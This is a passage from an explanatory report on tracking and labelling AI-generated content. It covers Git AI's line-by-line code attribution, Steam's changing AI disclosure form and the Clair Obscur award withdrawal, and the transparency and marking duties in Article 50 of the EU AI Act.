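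The commit histories were even less informative. Parreira and colleagues looked for trailers that credited an AI agent as co-author and found none in any of the three years. An auditor who relied on trailers would have concluded that nobody in the class had used AI. Commits per student rose from 26 in 2022 to 49 in 2025. Agents might have been committing code under students' names, or students might have been working faster, but Git recorded a human author in either case.

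## Git AI: tracking which AI-written lines remain

A commit trailer covers a whole commit, so it can't separate the lines an AI agent wrote from those a person wrote. Git AI, an open-source extension for Git, records authorship line by line and is designed to track each AI-written line for as long as it stays in the code. Aidan Cunniffe and Sasha Varlamov started the project in July 2025 to find out whether coding agents were making them more productive. According to Git AI's *About Us*, the dashboards of Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot showed how much code the agents had generated, but not how much of it reached a commit or was still in use weeks later. An output label requires the same information because it covers only the AI-written work that remains.

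### From an agent's edit to a Git note

Git AI relies on hooks, which are commands that a coding agent runs automatically before and after it edits a file. Git AI's announcement of version 1.0 describes the process:

1. Just before the agent edits a file, a hook saves a checkpoint, a record of what has changed since the previous checkpoint. Git AI attributes these changes to a person.
2. The agent edits the file.
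3. As soon as the agent finishes, another hook saves a new checkpoint, and Git AI marks the latest changes as AI-written.
4. When someone commits, Git AI condenses the checkpoints into a log of the lines each agent session wrote, and attaches the log to the commit as a Git note.

In an example from Git AI's current documentation, a note records that one session wrote lines 1–8 and 10–21 of a file and another wrote lines 9 and 22–30. The note also lists the agent and the model, and links to the full session.

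These line numbers are correct only for that commit, because a line added later at the top of the file pushes the others down. To find out who wrote line 50 of the current file, Git AI first runs "git blame", the Git command that finds the commit that last changed a line. Suppose the line was number 38 in that commit. Git AI then looks for line 38 in the commit's note and, if an agent session wrote it, displays the agent's name.

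Programmers also tidy their history before publishing it. They might amend the latest commit, squash several into one, or rebase a series, which moves it on top of newer code. These operations create new commits with new hashes, but the notes stay attached to the old ones, so Git AI writes new notes afterwards. For a squash, it merges the old logs. For a rebase, it goes through the new commits in order and looks for text that matches AI-written lines in the originals. Early versions intercepted every Git command to do this, but since version 1.2 the tool has worked in the background, as Cunniffe explains in *Git AI Everywhere*.

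A simpler tool by the programmer Marty Lamb lacks this step and can mislabel lines as a result. It adds a marker such as "[AI:Codex]" to the author's name whenever an agent makes a commit. Suppose someone squashes a commit of 70 AI-written lines together with one of 30 handwritten lines. As Lamb explains, every line gets the marker if the agent makes the combined commit, and none does if the developer makes it.

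### Why the makers reject detectors

Git AI's documentation calls "detecting" AI code an anti-pattern, programmers' term for a popular but bad solution. The agents can report exactly which lines they wrote, so nobody needs to guess from the finished code. The makers don't publish error rates for detectors or for their own tool, but the argument is reasonable. A short function can often be written in only a few natural ways, and a person and a model may well write it the same way. Even a perfect detector couldn't identify which session a line came from.

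Git AI still has to make some inferences. During a rebase, it must determine whether a slightly altered line is the same line as before. Some agents commit under their own names from a company's servers. If such a commit has no note, Git AI infers from the email address or username that an agent wrote it, according to its *Changelog*. Both inferences rely on records rather than the style of the code, so they are probably much more reliable than a detector's guess.

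### One hundred lines from an agent

Suppose an agent writes a new 100-line file. The developer deletes 40 lines, rewrites 20, leaves the other 40 unchanged and commits the result. A month later, a colleague replaces the 40 remaining AI-written lines with 40 handwritten ones.

| Stage | Process label | Commit's note | Line-by-line view of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has finished, but nobody has committed | Applies | Doesn't exist yet | All 100 lines from AI |
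| After the developer's commit | Applies | 40 AI lines | 40 of 60 lines from AI |
| After the colleague's commit | Still applies to the file | Developer's commit: 40 AI lines. Colleague's commit: none | No lines from AI |

An output label with a 50 percent threshold would apply to the file after the developer's commit, when 67 percent of it is AI content, but not after the colleague's commit.

The note on the developer's commit doesn't change, and it still describes that commit accurately. An auditor who read it as a description of today's file would make the same mistake as software that draws an old AI rectangle on a cropped photograph. The 40 lines the developer deleted never entered Git's history, so only a record of the agent session would contain them.

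### Generated, accepted and overridden lines

Git AI's statistics count AI lines in several ways that are easy to confuse. This is how they would apply to the developer's commit:

| Statistic | Documented meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| total_additions | None given, presumably every line the session added | 100 |
| ai_additions | Lines in the commit attributed to AI | 40 |
| human_additions | Lines in the commit attributed to a person | 20, if Git AI recorded the rewriting |
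| unknown_additions | Lines in the commit that nothing attributes to anyone | 20, if it didn't |
| ai_accepted | AI lines committed without any human edits | 40 |
| overriden_lines | None given | 20, or 60 if deleted lines count |

Git AI's *CLI Reference* lists the session totals without defining them. Git AI's *Commit Stats* defines the other four, and adds that "ai_accepted" is currently equal to "ai_additions". A manager who divided one by the other would get an acceptance rate of 100 percent for every commit. Most people would instead want the share of the agent's 100 lines that the developer kept, which is 40 percent here.

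Git AI seems to have changed how it calculates the acceptance rate. *git-ai*, a copy of the project's introduction for developers, has an example in which 47 of 76 AI lines were accepted, a rate of 62 percent. A team that compared old figures with new ones might see a large improvement that came only from the change in calculation.

The "unknown" category is useful because it keeps lines of unknown origin separate from human-written ones. In the documentation's example, a commit adds 93 lines, of which 81 came from AI, 8 from a person and 4 from an unknown source, so the AI share is between 87 and 91 percent. Counting the unknown lines as human would have made 87 percent look like an exact figure.

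The documentation describes totals over several commits as a sum of the figures for each commit, so they don't reliably show what remains. For the example file, they would show 40 AI lines out of 100 added, even though no AI-written line is left. Only the line-by-line view provides the information needed for an output label.

Span, a company that sells engineering statistics, counts AI lines when a developer accepts them in the editor and compares them with the lines that later reach the shared code. Its help page *What is the definition of Accepted AI lines* (2026) explains why this can produce AI percentages above 100. If a developer accepted 100 AI lines but merged only 60 of them, the figure would be 167 percent.

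### What the record misses

Git AI depends on reports from the agents it supports. Like software that logs a student's writing, it can't recognize text that someone pastes or retypes from a chatbot's website. No agent reports those lines, so Git AI counts them as human or unknown. Its makers could catch some of these cases by logging keystrokes or watching files, but they have ruled out both.

An unsupported agent leaves the same gap, and support can lapse without anyone noticing. According to the changelog, Copilot's command-line tool and Codex's desktop app renamed their editing tools, and Cursor added a new one. Each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI added support for it. The fixes presumably didn't restore the missing marks in existing commits, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that AI use fell during those weeks.

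The line record doesn't show designs suggested by AI either. If an agent proposes a database layout and the developer writes the code by hand, the note lists no AI lines. Git AI can log a session that produced no code, so a record of the conversation may exist, but no line will link to it.

Git AI's list of capabilities also includes three Git operations that the tool doesn't track. One is "git mv", the ordinary command for renaming a file. The other two, bulk rewrites of a project's history and Git's "replace" command, are less common. Merges made on the websites of GitHub and similar services keep their attribution only if the project has installed extra software.

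Git AI has sometimes failed on operations it does support, too. According to the changelog, some teams lost attribution under heavy load, and the developers then rebuilt this part of the program and tested it with random sequences of operations. The front page's promise that attribution survives rebases, merges and squashes describes the goal, but it can't be relied on for every commit in an older project.

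Whole lines are also a coarse unit. In an example from the command reference, a programmer called Alice has written "let x = 1;" and Cursor changes the 1 to a 2. Git AI then credits the whole line to Cursor. It works the other way too: if Alice corrects one character in an AI-written line and commits the change, "git blame" points to her commit and the line becomes hers. In the example with 100 lines, the colleague could have added one harmless space to each of the 40 remaining AI lines and produced the same final result, 0 percent AI. (Automatic formatting programs are an exception, because Git AI keeps the AI attribution when they rearrange a line.)

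A separate category for mixed lines would help. Git AI seems to have had one, since the older example of its commit summary shows 6 percent human, 2 percent mixed and 92 percent AI. But a "mixed" line could be anything from an AI line with one character changed to a human line that an agent had almost entirely rewritten.

### Who could change the record

A Git AI note is unsigned text. Anyone with write access to the project's notes can replace one without changing the commit. Git keeps a history of changes to notes, so an auditor with an older copy might spot the replacement, but someone with enough control over the project can overwrite that history too.

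Developers can falsify a note before it is finished by running the same checkpoint commands that agents run. One command marks the current changes as an agent's work, which developers might be tempted to do at a company that sets targets for AI use. Another clears the log of uncommitted changes, which someone could use to hide an agent's work.

agentdiff, a similar open-source tool, addresses part of this problem with signatures. Its hooks record the agent, the model, the line ranges and the start of the prompt. When the developer commits, the tool can sign this record with the developer's private key. Teammates publish their public keys in the project, and a "verify" command uses them to detect later changes to a record.

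agentdiff's documentation claims that provenance "proves" while detection "guesses", but the signature proves less than that. Before the commit, the captured edits are in an ordinary file on the developer's own computer. A developer could delete an entry from this file and then sign what was left, and the signature would be valid. Signed Content Credentials can be incomplete in the same way.

Developers may also have a stronger incentive to cheat, because agentdiff lets a project reject contributions with too much AI code. Its sample policy sets the limit at 80 percent. A pull request with 100 AI lines and 10 human lines is 91 percent AI. If the developer retyped 12 of the AI lines by hand, the recorded share would fall to exactly 80 percent and the request would pass, even though the code was the same.

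A record is safer when someone other than the developer signs it. attested-delivery's *AI Provenance via git-creep Trailers Injected into SLSA externalParameters*, a design document for one software project, reserves cryptographic proof for commits that an agent makes by itself on GitHub's servers. The proof relies on a short-lived certificate tied to GitHub's identity system and entered in a public log, so no developer holds a key that could sign a false record. However, it doesn't cover the work developers do with agents on their own computers, where human and AI lines are hardest to tell apart.

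### Records of lines and records of sessions

A line record shows what is left of an agent's work, but not why the agent wrote it. Other tools save the whole session, including the developer's instructions and the agent's replies. con/serve's *Git AI*, a guide for research software projects, names git-memento, which attaches conversations to commits as Git notes, and Entire, which keeps full sessions on separate branches. The guide recommends using both kinds of tool together, line records to answer "Who wrote this line?" and saved sessions to answer "Why was this change made?"

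Git AI's introduction for developers gives an example of what a session can add. An agent that could read only the code described how one of Git AI's components sent error reports. Another agent, which could also read the original session, explained that the component worked that way because Cunniffe had told the agent in that session that sending reports must not delay the program's exit. Stetsenko (2026) calls such lost reasons "Decision Shadows" and argues that they pile up until a project's code works but nobody can explain it.

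Sessions could also settle arguments that line records can't. If a kernel developer dictated every line to an AI, as in Hildenbrand's example, the note would attribute all of the code to AI, but the session would show that the developer made the decisions. An auditor couldn't tell from the session alone whether any of that code is still in the kernel, though, and long transcripts take time to read.

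Cursor's draft standard *Agent Trace* (January 2026) is meant to connect the two. It defines a format that any tool can use to record whether lines came from a person, an AI, a mixture or an unknown source, with a link to the conversation that produced them. To look up a line, software runs "git blame" to find the commit that last changed it, then finds the record for that commit, much as Git AI does.

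Agent Trace can also store a hash of a block of code, so software can recognize the block after someone moves it to another file. In the draft's example, the hash covers lines 42 to 67. If someone changed a single character in those 26 lines, the hash would no longer identify any of them.

The draft doesn't specify where tools should store the records or what should happen to them after a rebase. Most fields are optional, so a valid record can contain little more than a file name, a range of lines and the word "ai". An auditor could find the model's name and the full conversation in the records from one tool that follows the standard, but almost nothing in those from another.

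### Privacy, storage and measuring employees

Prompts can contain passwords, customer data or a company's plans, so storing them with the code is risky. Since version 1.0, Git AI has kept sessions outside Git, and its notes contain only links to them. By default, agentdiff copies roughly the first 100 characters of each prompt into its records, though developers can turn this off. Once a developer publishes the records, anyone who can read the project can read the excerpts.

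Keeping sessions out of Git makes them less useful for audits. In the free version of Git AI, the transcripts stay on the developer's own computer. If the developer leaves the company and somebody wipes the laptop, the notes will still show which lines came from AI, but the links to the transcripts, which record the reasons for the code, will no longer work. A company can avoid this by paying for shared storage, but then it holds a detailed record of how its employees work.

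Line records are small by comparison, but they can still cause trouble in very large projects. Another attribution tool, whogitit, warns when a single note exceeds 512 kilobytes and rejects notes above 4 megabytes. Git AI's makers found that in projects with about 1,000 commits an hour, so many people were updating the notes at once that some notes never reached the server. They now offer a separate database for such projects, so the attribution is no longer stored with the code.

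The company version of Git AI can import an organization chart and show team leaders their team's AI use. Ordinary members see only their own figures, and only the person who created a session can read its raw transcript. These limits are sensible, but the sample dashboard on Git AI's front page, *Track AI Code all the way to production*, lists individual pull requests with the author's name, the percentage of AI code and the cost of the AI in dollars. Developers who feared losing their jobs over a false Copilot trailer would have more reason to worry about this dashboard.

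The figures are also bad measures of skill. Git AI's *Personal Stats* describes the ratio of generated to committed lines as a good proxy for how well someone prompts an agent. The developer in the example generated 100 lines and committed 40, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. A developer who committed all 100 lines unread would get the best possible ratio, 1 to 1. Rewarding low ratios would discourage people from deleting bad code, or from asking an agent for three designs and keeping the best.

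The ratio makes more sense for comparing tools or types of task, or for a developer's private use. Cunniffe reports that teams using Git AI began keeping much more of their agents' code in late November 2025, and that the code also lasted longer after release. Cunniffe attributes this to the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The post gives no figures, but teams can measure this kind of change with line records, which they couldn't do with only a count of generated lines.

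### A neutral standard inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI hired Git AI's founders to help show that its coding agent, Codex, was worth the money, according to Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), which summarized a report by The New Stack. Git AI's website now describes the project as part of OpenAI. In November, OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre, a company that makes tools for storing and reviewing code.

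Git AI was presented as a standard that tied nobody to a single vendor. It compares how much code from each agent survives, but it now belongs to OpenAI, which makes one of those agents, Codex. It also needs regular updates to keep recognizing rivals' agents. If OpenAI fixed problems with Codex within a day but took a month to fix those with Claude Code, Claude's lines would be missing from the record in the meantime, even if nobody falsified anything.

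There is no evidence that this has happened. The website still lists Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini among the supported agents, and the changelog includes fixes for several of them. Agent Trace isn't obviously more neutral, since Cursor sells a coding agent too. But con/serve's guide lists other backers, including Cloudflare, Vercel and the maker of the agent Devin.

If OpenAI abandoned the tool, existing records would remain readable, because the notes use an open format and are stored as plain text in the project's own Git data. Other programs can already read them, as tracevault_core's *gitai.rs* does. The Apache 2.0 license also allows anyone to continue the software, but they would have to keep up with every change to the hooks of a dozen or more competing agents, and would need cooperation from the agents' makers to do it well.

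## Steam's change from AI used in development to AI content that players see

Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, at first asked developers to disclose AI-written code along with AI-made art, sound and text. Since January 2026, its form has focused on AI content that players see, hear or read. This changed Steam's label from something close to a process label into an output label. It now leaves out most code, which Git AI can track but players never see.

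### The 2024 rule and the 2026 form

Valve announced its first rule on January 10, 2024, and expected it to allow the release of most games that use AI, according to Wiggin's *Valve announces AI policy*. Developers had to describe their AI use in a survey before release, and Valve would show much of the answer on the game's store page. *Content Survey*, Valve's instructions for developers, distinguished two kinds of AI content. Pre-generated content was anything, including code, created "with the help of AI tools during development". Live-generated content was anything an AI model produced while someone played, such as a character's replies. The definition of pre-generated content didn't require it to remain in the finished game.

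In January 2026, the industry newsletter GameDiscoverCo noticed that Valve had rewritten its AI disclosure form. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* reports that developers now have to disclose pre-generated content only if it appears in marketing materials or "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* reports that, under the new wording, efficiency gains from AI-powered tools are "not the focus of this section", and the content that matters includes artwork, sound, narrative and localization.

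| AI use | 2024 rule | 2026 form |
|---|---|---|
| Concept art that players never see | Disclose | No disclosure |
| An assistant that writes some of the code | Disclose | Not the focus |
| Translation of the dialogue | Disclose | Disclose |
| An image on the store page | Not mentioned, but probably disclose | Disclose |
| Dialogue that a model generates during play | Disclose, and describe the safeguards against illegal content | The same |

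AI-written code ships with the game and runs on every player's computer, so an ordinary output label would cover it. Valve's form leaves it out because players don't experience it directly. But if an AI assistant writes code that draws a forest, players see the forest even though no image model made it, and the form leaves unclear whether it counts as AI content.

Valve's public instructions still had the 2024 wording in March 2026, so a developer who read both documents would have found conflicting advice about code. The instructions had the new wording by November, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026).

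### Clair Obscur's placeholder posters

*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game from the French studio Sandfall Interactive, went on sale in April 2025. Within days, players noticed a pillar covered in posters with what looked like AI-generated text and pictures. Sandfall replaced them with custom work within five days, according to GamesBeat's *Clair Obscur*, and the patch notes mentioned only a "placeholder texture".

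That summer, Sandfall's co-founder François Meurisse told the Spanish newspaper El País that the studio had used "some AI, but not much". El País later updated the article to state that nothing in the game was made with generative AI. GamesRadar+'s *Clair Obscur* reports a fuller account that the game's director, Guillaume Broche, gave in December. Broche said that "everything in the game is human made" and that the team had tried AI in 2022, disliked it, and used it for placeholder textures, which they removed once they found them in the game.

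The Indie Game Awards had a stricter rule. ScreenHub's *The Indie Game Awards 2025* reported that, when nominations opened, games developed with generative AI in any fashion were "strictly ineligible". When submitting *Clair Obscur*, a representative of its developer, Sandfall, agreed that the studio had used no generative AI in development. The game won Game of the Year and Debut Game on December 18, 2025. By December 21, the organizers had withdrawn both awards, which went to *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*.

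The organizers said that Sandfall confirmed on the day of the show that it had used AI art. Destructoid's *Clair Obscur* suggests instead that they learned that day of the months-old El País remark. They knew that the posters were gone. Bang Premier's *Clair Obscur* quotes them as saying that the assets "were patched out and it is a wonderful game", but that the game still broke the regulations.

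This is how the award's rule and both versions of Steam's rule would treat the posters, although the 2026 form didn't exist at the time:

| What happened to the AI posters | Indie Game Awards | Steam's 2024 rule | Steam's 2026 form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandfall replaces them before release (hypothetical) | Ineligible | Disclose | No disclosure |
| They are on sale with the game | Ineligible | Disclose | Disclose |
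| Sandfall has replaced them by patch | Ineligible | Disclose | No disclosure |

The organizers and a shop using the 2026 form could both be right about the patched game. The award honors how a team made its game, and replacing the posters didn't change that. A shop describes what customers get if they buy the game today, and that version no longer has the posters. Broche's statement is also consistent with the disqualification if it refers to the patched game, but the declaration to the organizers was false even after the patch.

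Sandfall may also have been unable to fill in an output declaration correctly at launch. If Broche is right that the team hadn't noticed the leftover textures, an honest developer would have answered "no" while the posters were in the game. A large game has thousands of textures, so an accurate answer requires a record of which ones came from AI. (In 2025, the broader rule applied anyway. Tech4Gamers' *Expedition 33 Disqualified From Indie Game Awards For Using Generative AI* claims that the game broke it, which would mean that its store page had no AI notice, but doesn't describe the page.)

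### What developers have to count

Before Steam rewrote its disclosure form, a PC Gamer writer asked whether developers had to disclose using Photoshop's generative fill in private concept art, a few code snippets from Claude, or a marketing spreadsheet from ChatGPT. The 2026 form fairly clearly excludes the concept art and the spreadsheet, and it probably excludes the code. It is less clear whether the form covers AI material that somebody has reworked.

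In June 2026, players found an AI disclosure on the Steam page for *Tomb Raider: Legacy of Atlantis*. According to the disclosure, TechRadar's *At least they're honest about it* reports, the studio, Crystal Dynamics, had used AI for early exploration and temporary content, and people had "replaced or refined" any AI-assisted assets. In an interview covered by Wccftech's *Crystal Dynamics Uses GenAI Tools with Tomb Raider*, the game's experience director, Jeff Adams, said the team might generate an object to see how it looks in a level. If they like it, he said, artists design and build it again by the usual methods, so that all finished content is "human-crafted".

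Techdirt's *'Tomb Raider' Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* objected that if this was true, the game didn't need a disclosure. That is a reasonable reading, but "refined" suggests that some AI material might remain in an altered form. The form's wording is also ambiguous. Its stated focus is "the use of AI in creating content that ships", which could cover an object that artists rebuilt from an AI model's design. But its yes-or-no question asks whether the game uses AI "to generate content", and the artists built that object themselves. The correct answer for such an object depends on whether a borrowed design counts as surviving AI content.

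If Crystal Dynamics did replace everything, its honest disclosure became misleading on Steam. Steam introduces the statement by saying that the developers describe how their game "uses AI Generated Content", so a customer who read only that heading would wrongly think the finished game contained some.

### Buyers who object to the process

Some buyers object to how a game was made, so replacing the AI material wouldn't satisfy them. McFerran (2026), in *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'*, quotes the animation director Samuel Deats, who calls generative AI "a massive art heist" because it was trained on artists' work. Others worry about jobs. If a studio generates its concept art instead of hiring an artist, redrawing the pictures later doesn't give that artist the work or pay the people whose pictures trained the model.

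Brian "Burgee", who made the game *Erenshor*, argues in GamesRadar+'s *Steam’s required AI disclosure is the right move* that players have "a right to choose what they're supporting". Kleffmann (2026) reports in *Some IGF Jury Members Decline to Vote for Any Game That Uses Gen AI* that some Independent Games Festival jurors went further in November 2026 and will no longer vote for games whose developers used generative AI, even for coding. This is their own position, not a festival rule. They can't rely on Steam's disclosures to identify all such games, because a game with AI-written code and no other AI content may not have one.

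Many people in the industry also want more than Valve now requires. PC Gamer's *Major industry survey* describes a GamesIndustry.biz poll of 826 workers:

| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Valve should make developers declare generative AI use | 88.4% |
| Disagree with limiting this to content "consumed by players" | 48.7% |
| Agree with that limit | 32.1% |
| AI placeholder audio is fine if actors replace it later | 82.9% |

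If everyone answered both questions, at least 71 percent support mandatory disclosure and accept AI placeholder audio, so supporting disclosure does not imply supporting a ban. However, 78.1 percent of respondents never used AI, and most worked at small studios, so the results may not reflect the views of developers who would have to disclose.

The ethical argument supports recording the process, but a bare "AI used" label would not help these buyers much. Someone who objects to the training data might reject a game made with a coding assistant, while someone who worries about illustrators' jobs might care only whether AI was used for the concept art. A checklist of tasks would help both, and 51.9 percent of the survey's respondents preferred one, compared with 28.4 percent who preferred a simple yes or no.

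### When half of new games have a label

Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, argued in November 2025 that game stores have no good reason to label AI use, since developers will soon rely on it for almost every game. Disclosures have since become much more common. In July 2025, nearly 8,000 games had one, or 7 percent of everything on Steam, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use ‘are up 800%’ this year* (2025). At Steam Next Fest, a festival of game demos, in June 2026, 1,704 of about 8,700 titles had one, as Washenko (2026), in *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos have a generative AI disclosure*, reports. The most recent yearly totals, from the tracking site SteamDB, appear in GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*:

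| Year of release | Games | Games with an AI disclosure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% |
| 2026, to December 1 | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% |

A Reddit user's analysis of about 63,600 releases found that 1.7 percent of games released in January 2024 carried an AI disclosure, compared with 26.4 percent in October 2025 and 49.9 percent in October 2026. Because Valve narrowed its disclosure rule during that period, the rise probably reflects more AI use, more honest answers, or both.

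All of these counts rely on developers' own disclosures, so they miss developers who use AI and don't admit it, but they also include games whose AI content isn't in the game itself. *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* (松本, 2026), a Japanese report on the Reddit analysis, breaks down the disclosed uses. Art came first at 63 percent, followed by text and translation at 30 percent, while 16 percent mentioned code. In 8 percent of cases, the developer had used AI only for the store page.

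A simple calculation shows when a label stops being informative. If a share *p* of games have a yes-or-no label, learning whether a particular game has it provides on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information, where one bit is the amount in a fair coin toss. The result is 0.12 bits for the 1.7 percent of January 2024, almost exactly 1 bit for October 2026, and 0.08 bits if 99 percent of games have the label. Steam's label therefore now divides new games about as evenly as a yes-or-no label can, although that doesn't make the division accurate or important to buyers.

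Sweeney's prediction is more convincing for a process label than for an output label. Nearly every studio may soon use AI for some code or paperwork, but many could still have people make all of their art and music. If so, an output label would remain useful for longer.

Sweeney has also argued that the label does harm. Koselke (2026), in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*, quotes his description of it as a "Scarlet Letter of AI" that makes success much harder for developers. This is somewhat at odds with his other argument, since a label can put a game at a disadvantage only while competing games lack it and customers care about the difference. (Epic runs a rival store, which had no comparable disclosure in November 2025.)

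The available figures can't show how much harm the label does. Among 2026 releases, 47 percent of games with fewer than 10 reviews had a disclosure, compared with 14 percent of those with at least 1,000. Games with a disclosure also had lower ratings, averaging 77 percent positive compared with 83 percent for games without one. Buyers might be avoiding labeled games, but hastily made games might also use more AI, and successful studios might disclose less of their AI use.

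### How to avoid or blur the disclosure

Valve checks the survey answers against the game and its store page, and in November 2026 it told developers that its reviewers check for proper disclosure of AI use. A reviewer might notice garbled lettering on a poster, but often can't tell where a well-made picture came from. 80 Level's *The number of Steam games featuring gen AI has increased eightfold* reported in 2025 that Valve often failed to require disclosure even when players could easily see the AI content.

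A developer could also have an artist trace an AI picture by hand. None of the original pixels would remain, but the composition, costumes and lighting might all have come from the model. Crystal Dynamics describes a legitimate version of this practice, and the finished picture wouldn't show how much the artist had added.

Developers write their own descriptions, so they can hide a lot of AI use in vague wording. "AI tools supported our creative process" could describe one discarded sketch or every character in the game. The risk is greater when an accurate description would reduce sales. At least one respondent to the GamesIndustry.biz survey planned to stop disclosing AI use once players no longer cared.

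A studio could launch with AI art, replace it after the first wave of sales, and then ask Valve to remove the notice. Indiecator's *Steam Next Fest Has An AI Problem* (2026) reports that some games have lost their disclosures after developers replaced AI assets. Under an output rule, removing the notice is correct for new customers, but earlier customers then have no public record of what they bought. *Clair Obscur* sold more than three million copies in its first 33 days, so many people may have played the version with the AI posters, even though Sandfall removed them quickly.

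To change their answers after approval, developers have to contact Steam Support and explain what has changed, so Valve should have a record of these removals. It could publish a dated note such as "contained AI-made posters until the first patch". This would be accurate for the current game, and buyers who care about the process would still learn that the studio had used AI.

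## What the law asks: EU transparency rules and US copyright registration

Valve can change its own rule for Steam at any time. Companies that offer AI tools in the European Union, or publish AI-made material there, must also follow Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. It took effect on August 2, 2026, and creates one duty when an AI system produces something and another when somebody publishes it. In the United States, authors who register a copyright must disclose AI-generated material only if it is in the work they submit.

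### Two duties at two moments

Article 50(2) applies to providers, the companies that develop AI systems and offer them under their own names. They must add a mark that software can read to the images, audio, video and text their systems generate, and give people a way to detect it. Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the people and organizations that use AI systems professionally. They must visibly label deep fakes and AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. People who use AI privately have no labeling duty, even if they share a deep fake on social media.

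The provider's duty resembles a process record because the tool marks the output when it produces it, before anyone knows whether the user will publish, rewrite or discard it. The deployer's duty resembles an output label because it depends on what the audience will see. If a newspaper generates a realistic crowd scene and then decides not to publish it, the provider's tool still has to mark the file, but the newspaper has nothing to label.

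The resemblance is imperfect because the mark is attached to the material, so removing the material normally removes the mark too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also state that providers don't have to keep a full history of where content came from and how it changed. An auditor who had only the newspaper's finished page couldn't tell from these marks that someone had generated a crowd scene and dropped it.

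The rules arrived in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 10 | The Commission published the final Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply |
| July 20 | The Commission approved the text of its guidelines |
| August 2 | Article 50 took effect |
| December 2 | The marking duty took effect for AI systems that were on the market before August 2 |

The Commission describes its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) as adopted on a web page last updated on November 5. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

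Deep fakes made before August 2 don't need a label. For text, the date of publication matters. If a chatbot wrote an article in July about an election and a website published it in September without reviewing it, the article needs a label.

### Which edits need a mark

Providers don't have to mark everything their tools touch. One exception covers "standard editing", which means preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. Another covers AI systems that don't substantially alter what the user supplied, or its meaning. The European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

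| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling, light polishing | Paraphrasing that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Translating a text | Summarizing a text |
| Reducing noise, small color corrections | Extreme changes to color or lighting that alter the message |
| Removing dust spots or red eye | Removing, replacing or adding objects or people in a way that changes the meaning |
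| Deleting a background, blurring faces | Replacing a face, changing a person's body shape or skin color |
| Filling in pixels to fit a new aspect ratio | Combining images in a way that misrepresents people or events |

Several of the earlier cases would be exempt. The dust-spot example probably covers the speck that PetaPixel removed to test Instagram's label, and the background-deletion example covers the Canva tool that led to labels on ordinary photographs. Even the AI-widened portrait might not need a mark if the photographer widened it only to fit a different frame.

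These exceptions depend mainly on meaning, as translation shows. An AI translation may share no words with the original, so even the narrowest definition would count all of it as surviving AI text. The Commission exempts it anyway because the content is still the author's. A summary also relies on the author's content, but the AI determines what is left out. The Linux kernel's guidelines, by contrast, do cover AI-translated patch descriptions.

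The Commission's list also includes some generous exemptions, such as converting black-and-white pictures to color. The software has to invent the colors, which could mislead people about a uniform or a flag in a historical photograph. The Commission would presumably answer that the exceptions must be assessed case by case.

Assessing edits case by case is difficult for a provider, because its software has to apply or omit the mark without any information about what the picture is for. Removing a trash can changes very little in a vacation photo but could change the whole story in a news photo about a garbage strike, and the editing tool performs the same operation both times. A cautious company could mark both pictures, since the guidelines exempt minor edits but don't forbid marking them. If platforms then turned every mark into a visible label, photographers would have the same problem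 they had with "Made with AI".

### Program code and unfinished material

The European Commission excludes source code, configuration files and comments that form an integral part of the code from the marking duty, because the duty is meant to help people recognize AI-made content and code is written for computers to run. Copilot's completions therefore don't need a mark under EU law, however much of them a programmer accepts.

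AI-written text about code is less clear. A long commit message is ordinary prose that other programmers read, and it isn't part of the program. The guidelines don't mention commit messages, so a provider would have to decide whether they count as "contextual information" that belongs to the code.

The guidelines also allow providers in film, game and advertising production to mark only the final output if unfinished AI material circulates only within a closed production process. This moves the rule closer to an output label, because a studio's temporary AI images may never need a mark. But the allowance wouldn't have covered AI posters that a studio left in a game by accident.

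### The two-layer marking rule

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how providers can meet the marking duty. Companies that sign it agree to add digitally signed metadata and, as a backup, an invisible watermark to images, audio, video and text documents that can hold metadata.

Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Signatories have to watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, even though the watermark may be unreliable at that length. They may restrict the text detector to verified experts, including journalists, researchers and educational organizations, because its results could mislead other people.

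The two required layers show that AI generated or changed something, but they don't have to show how much it changed. The Code only encourages companies to record the type of edit, such as "object removal", and recommends combining several edits into one entry. Detection tools also don't have to report what share of a file is AI-made or where the AI changes are. Companies can therefore leave out the information that an output label with a threshold would need.

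Signatories also promise to keep existing metadata when someone feeds a marked file into their AI system. This preserves evidence, but a mark could remain after the AI content it describes is gone, as in the cropped photograph with the missing tree. The Code lets companies change metadata to keep it accurate, so an editing program could correct the record if it could determine that no AI content was left.

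The Code is voluntary, and about 190 companies and organizations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Those that haven't signed must still obey Article 50 and show the authorities that their own methods are adequate. Violating Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

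### What counts as a deep fake

The AI Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented politician can be a deep fake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't.

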